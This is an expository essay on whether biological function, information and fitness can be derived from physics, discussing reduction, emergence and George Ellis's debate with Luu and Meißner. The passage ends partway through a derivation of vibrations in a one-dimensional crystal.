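# Can biological function, information and selection be derived from physics?

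## What a translation from physics to biology would have to do

A living cell consists of atoms, and physicists have well-tested laws for how atoms move and interact. Biologists describe the cell in other terms. They say that a gene carries information, that a pump in the membrane has the function of removing salt, and that one strain of bacteria has a higher fitness than another (roughly, its members can expect to leave more descendants). These terms do not occur in the equations of motion for atoms. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could translate them into statements about particles and forces.

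Almost all theorists in the field take complex systems, including living things, to consist entirely of physical parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, but they disagree about what follows from this. In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) separated two claims that earlier writers had conflated. He accepted that physics is general, meaning that every event that falls under a law of biology, psychology or economics is also a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. He rejected the further claim that the theories of those sciences reduce to physical theories. In 2020 the cosmologist George Ellis asked whether there is a "dictionary" from physics to biology, and answered that there is none for the variables that matter most. A dictionary in this sense is a rule that assigns a value of a biological variable to each physical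 state, or physical history, of a system.

### States, variables and the map between them

A microstate is a complete description of a system in the lower-level theory's terms. For a gas in classical mechanics, it lists the position and momentum of every atom, six numbers for each. A higher-level variable is a quantity or property of the whole system, such as temperature or fitness. Scientists get from microstates to higher-level variables by coarse-graining, which means grouping many microstates together and treating the group as one higher-level state. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, describes each level as a way of dividing possibilities into groups, so that someone using only that level's vocabulary cannot tell apart two possibilities in the same group. The levels need not form a single order, since biology and geology may both lie above physics without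 either lying above the other.

Grouping by itself is cheap. One could sort the microstates of a gas by whether the number of atoms in the left half of the box is odd or even, and nothing useful would come of it. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, state the condition that separates useful groupings from idle ones. Let *a* be a microstate, let Φ be the map that takes each microstate to its higher-level state, and let *E*(micro) and *E*(macro) be the laws that carry a state forward by some interval of time. The map has to satisfy

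Φ(*E*(micro)[*a*]) = *E*(macro)[Φ(*a*)].

A physicist can predict a later higher-level state from the current microstate in two ways. One is to calculate how the particles evolve and then apply the map. The other is to apply the map first and then use the higher-level law, without tracking the particles any further. Both methods must give the same result, though the agreement may be approximate and the map may apply only within a certain domain. The map must also stay fixed over time, since otherwise anyone could adjust it afterward until the two results agreed.

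Astronomers rely on such a map when they predict the Earth's orbit from the position and momentum of its center of mass and ignore everything else about its atoms. If they kept every atom's position but discarded the momenta, they would have far more data but could not predict the orbit. An effective theory is a higher-level theory that works in this way, within a limited range and with variables suited to that range.

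The condition depends only on the present state, but biologists often explain a trait by its past. Carroll and Parola answer that a description of the present can usually include whatever matters about the past, as it does with a person's memories. It is harder to say whether this works for biological function, so a dictionary is allowed to take whole histories as its input.

Carroll and Parola call emergence Type-0, or "featureless", when the consistency condition holds and the lower-level theory has no natural division into parts. Their example is the way classical mechanics arises from quantum mechanics. In Type-1, or "local", emergence, each part of the higher-level system consists of particular parts of the lower-level one. They divide this type by the length of the shortest computer program that computes the map. The density of a fluid is a "direct" case because its program is short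 (it counts the particles in a small volume and multiplies by their mass). An "incompressible" case is the glider, a moving pattern in the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider can hardly be defined more briefly than by listing the cell arrangements that make one up. In Type-2, or "nonlocal", emergence, the higher-level variable depends on widely scattered parts, as the existence of a treaty does. They expect this type to turn up in biology and the social sciences. In all these types the lower-level state determines the higher-level one.

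### Temperature, an entry that works

A gram of helium contains about 1.5 × 10²³ atoms, so its microstate runs to some 9 × 10²³ numbers. Its temperature is one number. For a gas of single atoms the entry in the dictionary reads

mean kinetic energy per atom = (3/2)*kT*,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, the right-hand side comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A helium atom with that energy travels at roughly 1,370 meters per second.

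The entry passes the consistency test. Suppose an insulated box holds equal amounts of helium at 200 K and 400 K, separated by a wall, and the wall is removed. Under the higher-level law, the gas settles at the average temperature, 300 K. The second route starts from the atoms' mean energies, 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ and 8.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Collisions transfer energy between atoms without changing the total, so the overall mean is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which the map converts to 300 K. This route also assumes that collisions spread the energy evenly. Newton's laws permit rare microstates from which the gas would not settle, so the two routes agree with overwhelming probability, but not always.

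The equation holds only if the gas is in equilibrium, is warm and thin enough for quantum effects to be negligible, and has atoms that move far more slowly than light. The observer must measure speeds relative to the gas as a whole, because throwing a bottle of helium across the room does not heat the helium. In a solid, the atoms vibrate about fixed places, and part of the thermal energy lies in the stretching of the bonds between them. In a very cold crystal, the equation fails. The radiation inside a furnace contains no atoms, but it has a temperature, which shows in how its energy is spread over the wavelengths. Temperature is an example of what philosophers call multiple realization, in which many different physical arrangements can make up the same higher-level state.

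One definition nevertheless covers all of these cases. Let Ω be the number of microstates open to a system when its energy is *E* and its volume is fixed. The entropy is *S* = *k* ln Ω, and the temperature *T* is defined by 1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*, the rate at which entropy grows with energy. For a gas of *N* single atoms, Ω is proportional to *E* to the power 3*N*/2. Then *S* is (3*N*/2)*k* ln *E* plus a constant, and d*S*/d*E* is 3*Nk*/(2*E*), so *E*/*N* = (3/2)*kT*, the entry for helium. With a different count of microstates, the same rule gives the temperature of a crystal or of light.

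### Determination, definition, derivation

Temperature does well by three standards that a biological variable might meet separately.

*Determination* requires that there be no difference in the biology without some difference in the physics, which philosophers call supervenience. In *Emergent Properties* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi uses set theory to show that this makes the higher-level state a function of the microstate. If no microstate goes with two different higher-level states, then each microstate goes with exactly one. Shalizi adds that reductionists ask for nothing more than this, though many of them do ask for more.

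The demand is weaker than it sounds, and it can be met trivially. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, complains that philosophers often speak of an "atom-for-atom replica" without listing the physical properties in which the replica has to match. If properties can be added to the list until they fix whatever they are supposed to determine, determination becomes trivially true. The extent of the system also matters, because a picture's beauty or an animal's thoughts may depend on things outside it. Many philosophers therefore compare whole worlds instead of single objects. The map from physics to biology can also have gaps. As Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) point out in *Extending List's Levels*, nobody expects the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere to settle any biological facts there beyond the absence of life.

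*Definition* requires being able to write the biological variable in physical terms at a manageable length. A mathematical function can exist without a short description, as with a table of random digits.

*Derivation* is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. The variable and its laws must come out of physics without anyone first borrowing them from biology. A compact physical formula for fitness would fail this requirement if someone could find it only because biologists had already explained which organisms were fit. Temperature can be derived without such borrowing, at least in hindsight. Mechanics already gives a reason to study energy, since collisions conserve it, and counting microstates at a given energy leads to temperature and to the law that two bodies in contact approach the same temperature.

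### Bridge laws and the argument from multiple realization

In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave what became the standard account of reduction. A theory reduces to a more basic one if we can deduce its laws from the basic theory together with bridge laws, which link the terms of the two. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, illustrates this with the cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. The rule follows from chemistry if we identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂.

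Butterfield, who defends Nagel, treats bridge laws as definitions. Each term *P* of the higher-level theory gets a sentence of the form "for all *x*, *x* is *P* if and only if φ(*x*)", where φ contains only lower-level vocabulary. He sets no limit on the length of φ and grants that finding the right one can take skill, imagination and luck. A reduction of this kind can therefore supply a definition and still fall short of derivation, because finding the definition may depend on higher-level knowledge. For example, a chemist may need a cook to identify which things taste sour before deducing the cook's rule.

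Fodor's objection starts from the form of the bridge laws. To reduce an economic law of the form "whenever *S*₁, then *S*₂" to physics, one needs a physical term *P*₁ that applies exactly where *S*₁ does, another, *P*₂, that matches *S*₂, and a physical law that leads from *P*₁ to *P*₂. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People have paid one another with strings of wampum, dollar bills and checks. A physical description that covered every payment would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike cases joined by "or".

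Fodor accepts that the list must exist if physics is general. But he argues that the items on it do not form a kind that physicists use in their laws, and that a bridge law would have to cover every possible system of money as well as the actual ones. Joining laws with "or" does not in general produce a law. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. On this view, economics is a separate science because of how the world is put together, and would be one even if economists could see every atom.

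Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. Pain in an octopus and pain in a human may have very different physical bases. If those bases have nothing in common, Kim argued in a passage that Butterfield quotes, then pain is "not the sort of property in terms of which laws can be formulated". That leaves a set of local reductions, one for each kind of nervous system. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, judged that much, but not all, of the case against reduction survives this criticism.

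A single physical formula for temperature covers helium, a crystal and the light in a furnace, and the laws of thermodynamics hold for all three, although they differ as much as wampum and checks do. So a higher-level variable can have very different physical realizations and still have a short physical definition, contrary to what Fodor's example may suggest, and it can still appear in laws. Both depend on whether the realizations share a physical feature that a formula can capture, which has to be determined for each variable.

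In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), the philosopher Elliott Sober attacks a different part of the argument. He takes reductionists to make at least two claims: that physics can in principle explain every individual event that a higher-level science explains, and that it can explain every higher-level law. Against the first claim, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on a side. A cubical peg 15/16 inch on a side fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of the molecules does not because it includes a mass of irrelevant detail. Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. If different brands of cigarette turned out to contain different carcinogens, their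 chemistry would still explain why smokers get cancer.

On laws, Sober answers that a deduction can explain a higher-level law even if it is "peppered with the word 'or'". If each way of realizing the cause leads by physical law to some way of realizing the effect, then physics accounts for the general rule. Butterfield considers this a decisive refutation. It is a good answer to the charge that long disjunctions cannot explain, but it does less to support derivation, because the deduction first requires a list of the realizations. Compiling that list for money, for example, requires an economist's account of what counts as a payment.

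### Why determination need not bring definition

List argues by counting that even if the physical facts settle the biological ones, a biological term need not have a physical definition, however long. The argument assumes that the world has infinitely many possible physical states. Any biological sentence, such as "this population is growing", is true in some of these states and false in the rest, so it picks out a set of them. A translation must be a physical sentence that is true in exactly that set.

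An infinite collection has uncountably many subsets, so no numbered list, even an endless one, can include them all. But the sentences of any ordinary language can be put in such a list, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet. Almost every set of physical states therefore has no sentence that describes it, and List concludes that translation is "the exception rather than the rule".

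A similar count shows that most definitions must be long even in finite systems. A row of *n* switches, each on or off, has 2ⁿ microstates, so the number of possible sets of microstates is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ formulas have at most *L* bits, so most sets have no formula much shorter than 2ⁿ bits. For 100 switches, that is about 10³⁰ bits, far more than a person could write down.

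Both counts concern sets picked at random, which is not how scientists choose their variables. Almost all real numbers also lack a finite definition, yet π has one. Similarly, "hotter than 300 K" belongs to the tiny minority of sets that can be described, and the terms of biology may too. List has proved that physics can determine a variable without that variable being definable in physical terms, but he has not shown that this is true of any biological variable.

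Dewar and colleagues give a small example of determination without translation. The lower-level language has infinitely many basic sentences, *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂, ..., which one can join only with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The higher-level language has a single basic sentence, *F*, which is true exactly when every *P* is true. The *P*s therefore determine *F*, but any finite sentence about them leaves some out. If all the *P*s are true and one of the omitted ones is switched to false, *F* becomes false while the finite sentence keeps its truth value, so that sentence cannot translate *F*.

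The gap between determination and definition here is largely due to how little the lower-level language can express. With the phrase "for every number *i*" added, *F* could be defined in one line. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that in a richer language, first-order logic, whenever a theory's other terms determine a term, they also define it. First-order logic has the words "for all" and "there exists", applies them only to individual things and allows only finite formulas. Suppose a theory *T* contains physical terms and a biological term *P*, and any two situations in which *T* is true, if they contain the same things and agree on all the physical terms, also agree on *P*. Then there is a finite formula φ in physical terms alone such that *T* entails "for all *x*, *x* is *P* if and only if φ(*x*)".

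The example of the *P*s does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the permitted situations are exactly those in which some theory *T* is true. The example violates that assumption. We can write "if *F* then *P*₀", "if *F* then *P*₁" and so on, but the converse would have to be "if *P*₀ and *P*₁ and *P*₂, and so on without end, then *F*", and no set of finitely long sentences is equivalent to that.

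Philosophers disagree about how often real sciences satisfy the assumption. Dewar and colleagues formulate it as the claim that some joint theory is true in all and only the possible combinations of physical and higher-level facts. They call this "reasonably strong" but maintain that it does not amount to assuming reduction outright. List thinks it comes close to assuming that the bridge laws are already available. Butterfield also raises a technical obstacle, which he takes from the philosophers Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson. First-order theories that include arithmetic are also true of unintended structures with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Scientists would want to exclude those structures, and once they do, Beth's theorem no longer applies. Arithmetic is then a proven case of determination without definition. The ordinary numbers, with addition and multiplication,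 determine which sentences of arithmetic are true, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true ones.

Even where Beth's theorem applies, it sets no limit on the length of φ. As Butterfield remarks, if a definition may run to a billion pages, nobody can be sure that none exists. The definition that the theorem guarantees may therefore be too long to use. List's count leaves room for a usable definition but gives no reason to expect one. The only way to learn whether fitness or function has a physical definition of manageable length is to look for one, by hand or, in simple enough systems, with an algorithm that searches for the map.

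### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers discussed derivability earlier under the name of emergence. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad held that some wholes, such as common salt, have properties that nobody could deduce, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. He still thought that the parts and their arrangement completely determine those properties. Quantum chemistry and molecular biology soon made such examples less convincing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and the view lost ground until the 1970s.

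The philosopher David Chalmers gave the distinction between weak and strong emergence its usual modern form. A high-level phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the lower-level domain, but truths about it can in principle be deduced from that domain. It is strongly emergent if it arises from the lower-level domain, but truths about it cannot be deduced from that domain even in principle. Chalmers's candidate for strong emergence is consciousness.

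Other writers distinguish weak from strong emergence differently. Some count a state as weakly emergent only if predicting it requires simulating every intermediate step, as Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes describe in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) instead counts a feature as weakly emergent if it is compatible with physicalism and strongly emergent if it is not. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, she avoids Chalmers's kind of test partly because deduction can also fail in cases that nobody regards as a threat to physicalism. Tarski's result gives some support to that worry, since arithmetical truth cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic even though it is nothing over and above the numbers.

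Strong emergence in Chalmers's sense is hard to reconcile with a complete physics of the parts. Carroll and Parola argue that if physicists have the right laws for electrons, those laws yield predictions for the electrons in a brain. Either the predictions are correct, and the behavior of the whole follows from them, or they are wrong, and so is the physics. Carroll and Parola see one way strong emergence could still occur, which they call Type-3 or "augmented" emergence. The higher-level theory would contain new variables that the microstate does not fix and that affect particles only in large assemblies of the right kind, so experiments on a few particles would never reveal them. This would be genuine downward causation, in which the state of a whole changes what its parts do. It would also violate determination, because one microstate could go with several higher-level states. They know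 of no reason in present physics to expect it.

Weak emergence requires much less. A biological variable with a billion-page physical definition could still be weakly emergent, since the length of a definition doesn't prevent deduction in principle. Anyone who claims that a variable is strongly emergent has to show that even a reasoner with unlimited time and memory couldn't deduce it from physics.

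## George Ellis's argument that no dictionary exists

Ellis (2020), in *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence*, takes on that burden for biology, which he claims is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. He was replying to two nuclear physicists, Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner, and most of their dispute concerned solids and subatomic particles. The dictionary came up late, when a referee asked Ellis about it.

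### The exchange of 2019 and 2020

In his 2016 book *How Can Physics Underlie the Mind?*, Ellis argued that biology cannot be reduced to physics because biological explanations always contain an element of purpose. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, replied with an argument based on effective field theories, which particle physicists build to cover a limited range of energies. One of their examples is Enrico Fermi's theory of how a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated the four particles as meeting at a single point. The decay passes through a heavy particle, the W boson, but experiments at low energies cannot resolve it. The theory therefore works very well at those energies and breaks down only near 100 billion electronvolts.

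An effective field theory contains constants that physicists can measure or calculate from the deeper theory. Luu and Meißner argue that once the constants are fixed, the two theories are equally valid descriptions within the effective theory's range. Anything the effective theory predicts is then deducible in principle from the level below, even if nobody can carry out the calculation, so this kind of emergence is weak. They add that strong emergence has produced no testable predictions and that people give up the label as science advances. They suggest that people in biblical times could have applied it to the rainbow.

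All of Luu and Meißner's worked examples come from particle and nuclear physics, so applying their method to living things is an extrapolation. Ellis objected to this step, arguing that the method needs a clean separation of energy scales, which living systems lack. He also pointed out that physicists choose the variables of an effective theory by looking at the phenomenon they want to describe. Luu and Meißner had said much the same, writing that emergent phenomena "dictate" the relevant variables.

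Ellis then rewrote his paper extensively. By July 1, 2020, it had a new title, *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, and a section on the dictionary. Luu and Meißner (2020), in *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, responded on July 22, but only to the first five versions, and they did not address the dictionary section. As an example of an effective theory that physicists derive from a deeper one, they gave a low-energy theory of bound states whose constants follow from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge. They also rejected the claim on which Ellis's argument about solids depends, that effective theories cannot handle broken symmetry. They admitted that they did not know whether effective field theories would apply to nerve cells and Darwinian evolution, but they refused to rule it out. They did not return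 to the question of purpose.

### What the existing dictionaries leave out

The referee asked whether a dictionary relating physical variables to biological ones might undermine the claim of strong emergence. Ellis grants that some dictionaries exist. One relates thermodynamics to how organisms use energy, and another relates scaling laws in physics (rules for how one quantity changes with another, such as size) to scaling laws in biology. But he holds that these supply only necessary conditions for life. For instance, every organism is an open system that exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, but so is a candle flame, which is not alive.

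Ellis argues that such dictionaries omit survival, function and information. Physics describes interactions between particles and has no concept of being alive or dead, so it cannot express survival, on which evolutionary theory depends. For function, he relies on the biologist Leland Hartwell and colleagues, who wrote in 1999 that organisms exist to reproduce, whereas rocks and stars have no purpose. Ellis's example is the Arctic cod, which lives in water that often falls below 0°C and makes antifreeze proteins that keep ice crystals from tearing its cells apart. Physics permits these proteins, along with an enormous number of others that no organism makes. Ellis explains why the cod has them by what they do for the fish. Information, he says, conveys meaning only in a higher-level context, such as a cell that responds to a signal in one way or another.

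The candle flame shows that one physical condition is not sufficient for life, but a combination of conditions might be. The absence of a word from physics doesn't prove much either. "Temperature" does not occur in Newton's laws, yet the dictionary has an entry for it. To rule out an entry for survival, Ellis would have to show that no combination of physical terms picks out the animals that survive, and he cannot show that by comparing vocabularies. He also lists rival definitions of life, by metabolism, self-production, Darwinian evolution and the use of information, and notes that hardly any of them resembles physics. The lack of an agreed definition is a real obstacle to translating "life" into physical terms, but part of that obstacle lies in biology, where the meaning of the word is still unsettled.

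In 2019, Luu and Meißner had tentatively offered a dictionary entry for purpose. They wrote that an organism's purpose may be to procreate and continue its species, and that this may be equivalent to minimizing energy "in some very complex phase space" (a space with one dimension for each variable of the system). They said that neither their explanation nor Ellis's was enough to decide the matter.

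Ellis answered "Indeed so", but argued that agreeing does not weaken his position. He takes the suggestion to refer to the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape represents a possible combination of genes or traits, its height represents fitness, measured by reproductive success, and natural selection tends to push populations uphill. If the landscape is turned upside down, biologists have a quantity to minimize. But nobody can draw the landscape without the concept of fitness, so Ellis calls it a productive theory within biology that does not come from physics. He makes a similar objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, in which "free energy" is a quantity from information theory, analogous to the thermodynamic one.

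Ellis's argument is stronger here, because Luu and Meißner did not specify which energy an organism minimizes or what the axes of the space are. Thermodynamic free energy is a poor candidate, because metabolism keeps an organism far from equilibrium, and an organism that settled at the minimum would be dead. But the failure of this one proposal does not rule out that some other physical quantity tracks reproduction.

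### Discovering a link and deducing from it

Ellis's main argument applies to any proposed entry, however good. It has three steps:

1. A derivation of the higher level from physics counts only if it runs strictly from the bottom up, with no higher-level concept put in along the way.
2. Any statement that links the levels puts such a concept in. An entry for survival has to group together all the arrangements of molecules that count as a surviving animal, and Ellis holds that one can define that group only by using concepts from the higher level.
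3. Physics alone therefore never yields the higher-level facts, and the higher level is strongly emergent.

On a strict reading of the argument's first step, even temperature would be strongly emergent, because the dictionary entry for helium links the mean energy of the atoms to "temperature", a word that mechanics lacks. Ellis accepts something close to this, since he counts the properties of metals and semiconductors and the direction of time as strongly emergent. But if the argument covers so much of physics, it cannot show that the gap between physics and biology is special.

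The problem lies in the phrase "put in". A scientist may need a higher-level concept to *find* a dictionary entry. But once the entry has the form "*x* is *P* if and only if φ(*x*)", with φ entirely in physical terms, a reasoner can replace *P* with φ in any deduction. The definition adds a word but no new claim about particles, which is why Butterfield accepts such definitions as part of a reduction. Ellis himself quotes Butterfield's remark that "One can have emergence with reduction, as well as without it". Ellis's argument shows at most that nobody could have discovered the entry by studying physics alone. Strong emergence in Chalmers's sense requires that nobody could deduce the higher-level facts even with the entry.

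Ellis could fairly reply that we need biological knowledge to match φ to what biologists mean by *P*. This counts against deriving *P* from physics, but not against defining *P* in physical terms or against physical facts determining whether *P* applies.

Both sides appeal to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay *More Is Different* draws a similar distinction. Anderson accepted reductionism but denied that it means we can start from the fundamental laws "and reconstruct the universe". He wrote that each level needs new laws and concepts, "requiring inspiration and creativity to just as great a degree" as the one before. Ellis takes this to mean that scientists could not deduce the new concepts from lower levels. Luu and Meißner reply that Anderson never says the deduction is impossible in principle. Their reading fits the quoted words better, since people may need creativity to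 find a theory even if it could be deduced in principle.

The history of discovery largely supports Ellis. He defines a genuine bottom-up prediction as one made without knowing in advance what will emerge, and he finds only a few, including Maxwell's electromagnetic waves, Dirac's antiparticles and black holes. McKenzie notes in his review *Emergence* (2025, revised July 2026) that theorists failed to predict most new states of matter, including superconductors, although they knew the laws that electrons and nuclei obey. Theorists did predict some, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surfaces, but they all worked from simplified models rather than the full equations for a material of a particular chemical composition.

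McKenzie separates three senses of "prediction" that participants in the dispute tend to conflate. Logical prediction means deducing a property of the whole solely from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Historical prediction means that somebody made such a deduction before the experiment. Dynamical prediction means forecasting how a system will evolve, which chaos can prevent. Ellis describes a scarcity of successful historical predictions, whereas Chalmers's definition concerns logical prediction. Ellis had also challenged Luu and Meißner to derive a theory of high-temperature superconductivity. They similarly argue that their failure to do so does not confirm strong emergence. They grant that physicists look at nature for guidance, and they see nothing wrong with that in an experimental science.

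### The objection from particle data

One objection to Ellis's argument is that the position and momentum of every proton, neutron and electron in an animal, together with the forces between them, determine everything those particles do next. The animal's behavior would follow from these numbers even if no one could recognize an animal in them, so it would be only weakly emergent. Ellis reports that others have pressed this objection on him strongly, and the astronomer Martin Rees has put forward a version of it. Ellis gives several answers.

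Ellis's first reason is quantum chance. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the outcome of a measurement or a radioactive decay, and single events can have large effects. Cosmic rays cause errors in computer memories and alter genes, sometimes enough to cause cancer or change the course of evolution. The same initial data could therefore have led to different species.

This defeats the claim that the particle data fix a unique future, but a dictionary requires only that the physical state or history that *actually occurs* fixes the biology. Once a cosmic ray has struck a gene, the altered molecule is part of the microstate. Before the strike, physics gives probabilities for the possible histories, and a dictionary would convert them into probabilities for biological outcomes. Biologists cannot predict the strike either, so the chance does not come from a higher level.

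Ellis's second answer concerns chaos. In a heated fluid, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the whole pattern of flow, and nobody can set that state with infinite precision. If an error doubles every second, an error of one part in ten billion becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 33 seconds, and measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten seconds. Ellis concludes that the outcome is unpredictable in principle and that classical physics is not causally closed.

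The arithmetic limits what forecasters can predict, because their data are finite. Chalmers's test concerns what follows from the complete lower-level facts, and in classical mechanics an exact microstate has only one future, however chaotic the motion. Ellis could deny that exact values exist, but then classical physics would also contain chance, and the reply to his first answer would apply again. In either case, the example is a nonliving system, a pan of fluid, so chaos can't explain why biology in particular should lack a dictionary.

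The remaining answer distinguishes what happened from why it happened. A mouse grows because its cells divide. Ellis points out that billions of different particle arrangements could make up the same growth. From a record of one set of trajectories, we can learn where the particles went, but not that the other arrangements would have led to the same result. He therefore takes the real cause to be the whole class of arrangements, which the higher-level variable refers to.

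This is his best answer, and it explains why biologists would keep their own variables even if they had unlimited computing power. It resembles Putnam's argument about the peg and the board, and Sober's reply, that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation, applies here too. He also concedes the point at issue, because someone who says that the particle record leaves out why something happened has granted that it contains what happened. The reasoner in Chalmers's definition is also not confined to one record and, with unlimited time, could calculate what every other arrangement would have done and find that they all lead to growth. It would still need to know which arrangements to group together, which is again the question of definition.

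### Causal completeness

An older argument, which Ellis traces to Jaegwon Kim, underlies the objection from particle data. Suppose that physics is causally complete at the level of particles, meaning that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient cause at that level. Suppose also that the microstate determines the higher-level state. Then the microstate already brings about whatever the higher-level state seems to bring about, and downward causation is redundant.

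Ellis argues that basic physics must be incomplete because its equations do not give the right results for a real device until a physicist adds terms that come from the higher level. His example is a transistor in a computer. He starts with an equation for the total energy of the ions and electrons, which accounts for their motion and the electrical forces between each pair. To describe the transistor at work, he adds a term for the voltage on its gate, and the program running on the computer determines when that voltage changes. Different algorithms produce different flows of electrons, which he takes as evidence that the algorithm is a cause.

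But the voltage on the gate comes from electric charges elsewhere in the computer. The equation for the transistor is incomplete because the transistor is an open system that its surroundings act on. A larger system that includes the memory chips and the power supply also includes the stored program, as a pattern of charges. Two computers running different algorithms have different microstates, so comparing them does not separate the algorithm's influence from that of the particles.

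Much of Ellis's case fails to distinguish what follows from the laws of physics alone from what follows from the laws combined with a microstate. He argues that Newton's laws do not by themselves make a clock tell the time, because the spring and gears have to constrain the atoms. The spring and gears do constrain the atoms, but their arrangement is part of the clock's microstate. Similarly, the laws alone do not imply that any fish makes antifreeze. A dictionary takes states or histories as its input, so it is not meant to derive the existence of antifreeze-making cod from the laws alone.

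If the whole really did add something, the laws for particles would need an extra term. Carroll and Parola write out what it would look like. In simplified form, with *a* for the state of one particle,

*a*(later) = *E*(self) + *E*(interactions) + σ × *E*(new).

The first term depends on the particle's own state, and the second on the particles it interacts with. The third expresses what Carroll and Parola call Type-3, or augmented, emergence. Its factor σ is zero except in special large arrangements of particles, such as a brain. Such a theory would have to respect the conservation laws, at least as closely as experiments require, and avoid runaway instabilities. Carroll and Parola doubt that any such term exists, but they mention the origin and evolution of life, along with consciousness, as problems hard enough to make the framework useful.

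If living things showed strong emergence of this kind, electrons in a cell would depart from the predictions of quantum theory. Ellis does not believe that they do. He writes that he advocates no modification whatever to the laws of physics, and that biology changes their outcomes through structures and constraints that vary over time. In that case σ is zero, and the laws, together with the microstate of the organism and its surroundings, give the correct behavior of every particle, or the correct probabilities. His remaining claim concerns the step from the behavior of particles to statements about survival or function, and the obstacle he has identified there is that the definitions are hard to find.

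### Later developments

In *Quantum physics and biology*, Ellis (2023) has since denied that a living cell, a cat or a brain has a single wave function, the mathematical object that gives the complete state of a system in quantum theory. He proposes that only local wave functions exist, each valid in a small region, and that together they cover the organism as the maps in an atlas cover the globe. He holds that only the linked levels taken together are causally complete. If he is right, the quantum microstate of a whole cell, which a dictionary would need as its input, does not exist as a single object. That would undermine the particle-data objection.

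His main reason is that the equation for the wave function is linear: the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Organisms are full of feedback loops, which bring different starting states to the same end, and Ellis argues that no linear equation for a single wave function can describe that. The inference is weak. As Carroll and Parola set out, when a wave function is narrow enough and its parts are nearly independent, the average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's equations:

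*m* d⟨*x*⟩/d*t* ≈ ⟨*p*⟩ and d⟨*p*⟩/d*t* ≈ −∂*V*/∂*x*,

where *V* is the potential energy. For most forces these equations are *not* linear in the position, although the equation for the wave function is. Feedback loops also reach the same end only if we ignore their surroundings. Two rooms that start at different temperatures and end at 20°C have used different amounts of heat, so the rooms together with their heaters and the air outside end in different states.

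Ellis's second reason is harder to dismiss. Measurement seems to make a wave function collapse to a definite outcome, and the linear equation does not describe this. Physicists disagree about what happens. Ellis defends a version of the Copenhagen interpretation, in which the measuring apparatus is classical, and rejects the many-worlds view, in which no collapse occurs. But his position would apply to a thermostat or a tank of warm water as much as to a cell. A patchwork of local wave functions, with classical variables where the wave functions no longer apply, would also be a physical description, and a dictionary could take it as input.

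Reviewers of the wider debate have not adopted strong emergence as the general meaning of "emergence". McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the individual parts lack. He says that nobody has established whether unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for such novelty. He credits Butterfield with rigorously proving that reduction succeeds in four systems with novel and robust behavior, but also reports the chemist Hans Primas's opposing claim that there is no well-founded, non-trivial example of one theory reducing to another.

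## Vibrations in a crystal

Ellis gives two separate reasons for calling biology strongly emergent: organisms evolve by natural selection, and they are made of molecules whose shapes break the symmetry of the underlying laws. For the second reason, he relies on a general argument that he works out for crystals. It is his most formal argument, and physicists understand crystals well enough to check it step by step. If it fails for crystals, it cannot support the claim about organisms.

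### A chain of masses and springs

The simplest model of a crystal is a row of equal masses *m*, a distance *a* apart when at rest, with a spring of stiffness *K* between each pair of neighbors. Let *u*ₙ be the distance of the *n*th mass from its resting place, measured along the row. The spring on its right pulls it with a force *K*(*u*ₙ₊₁ − *u*ₙ), and the spring on its left pulls it back with a force *K*(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁). Newton's second law then gives

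*m* d²*u*ₙ/d*t*² = *K*(*u*ₙ₊₁ + *u*ₙ₋₁ − 2*u*ₙ).

Every mass depends on its neighbors, so nobody can solve these equations one at a time. But a traveling wave, *u*ₙ = *A* cos(*kna* − *ωt*), solves all of them together. Here *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength, and *ω* is 2π times the frequency. In such a wave the displacements of the two neighbors add up to 2 cos(*ka*) *u*ₙ, and the acceleration is −*ω*²*u*ₙ. It follows that *mω*² = 2*K*(1 − cos *ka*) = 4*K* sin²(*ka*/2), or

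*ω* = 2√(*K*/*m*) |sin(*ka*/2)|.

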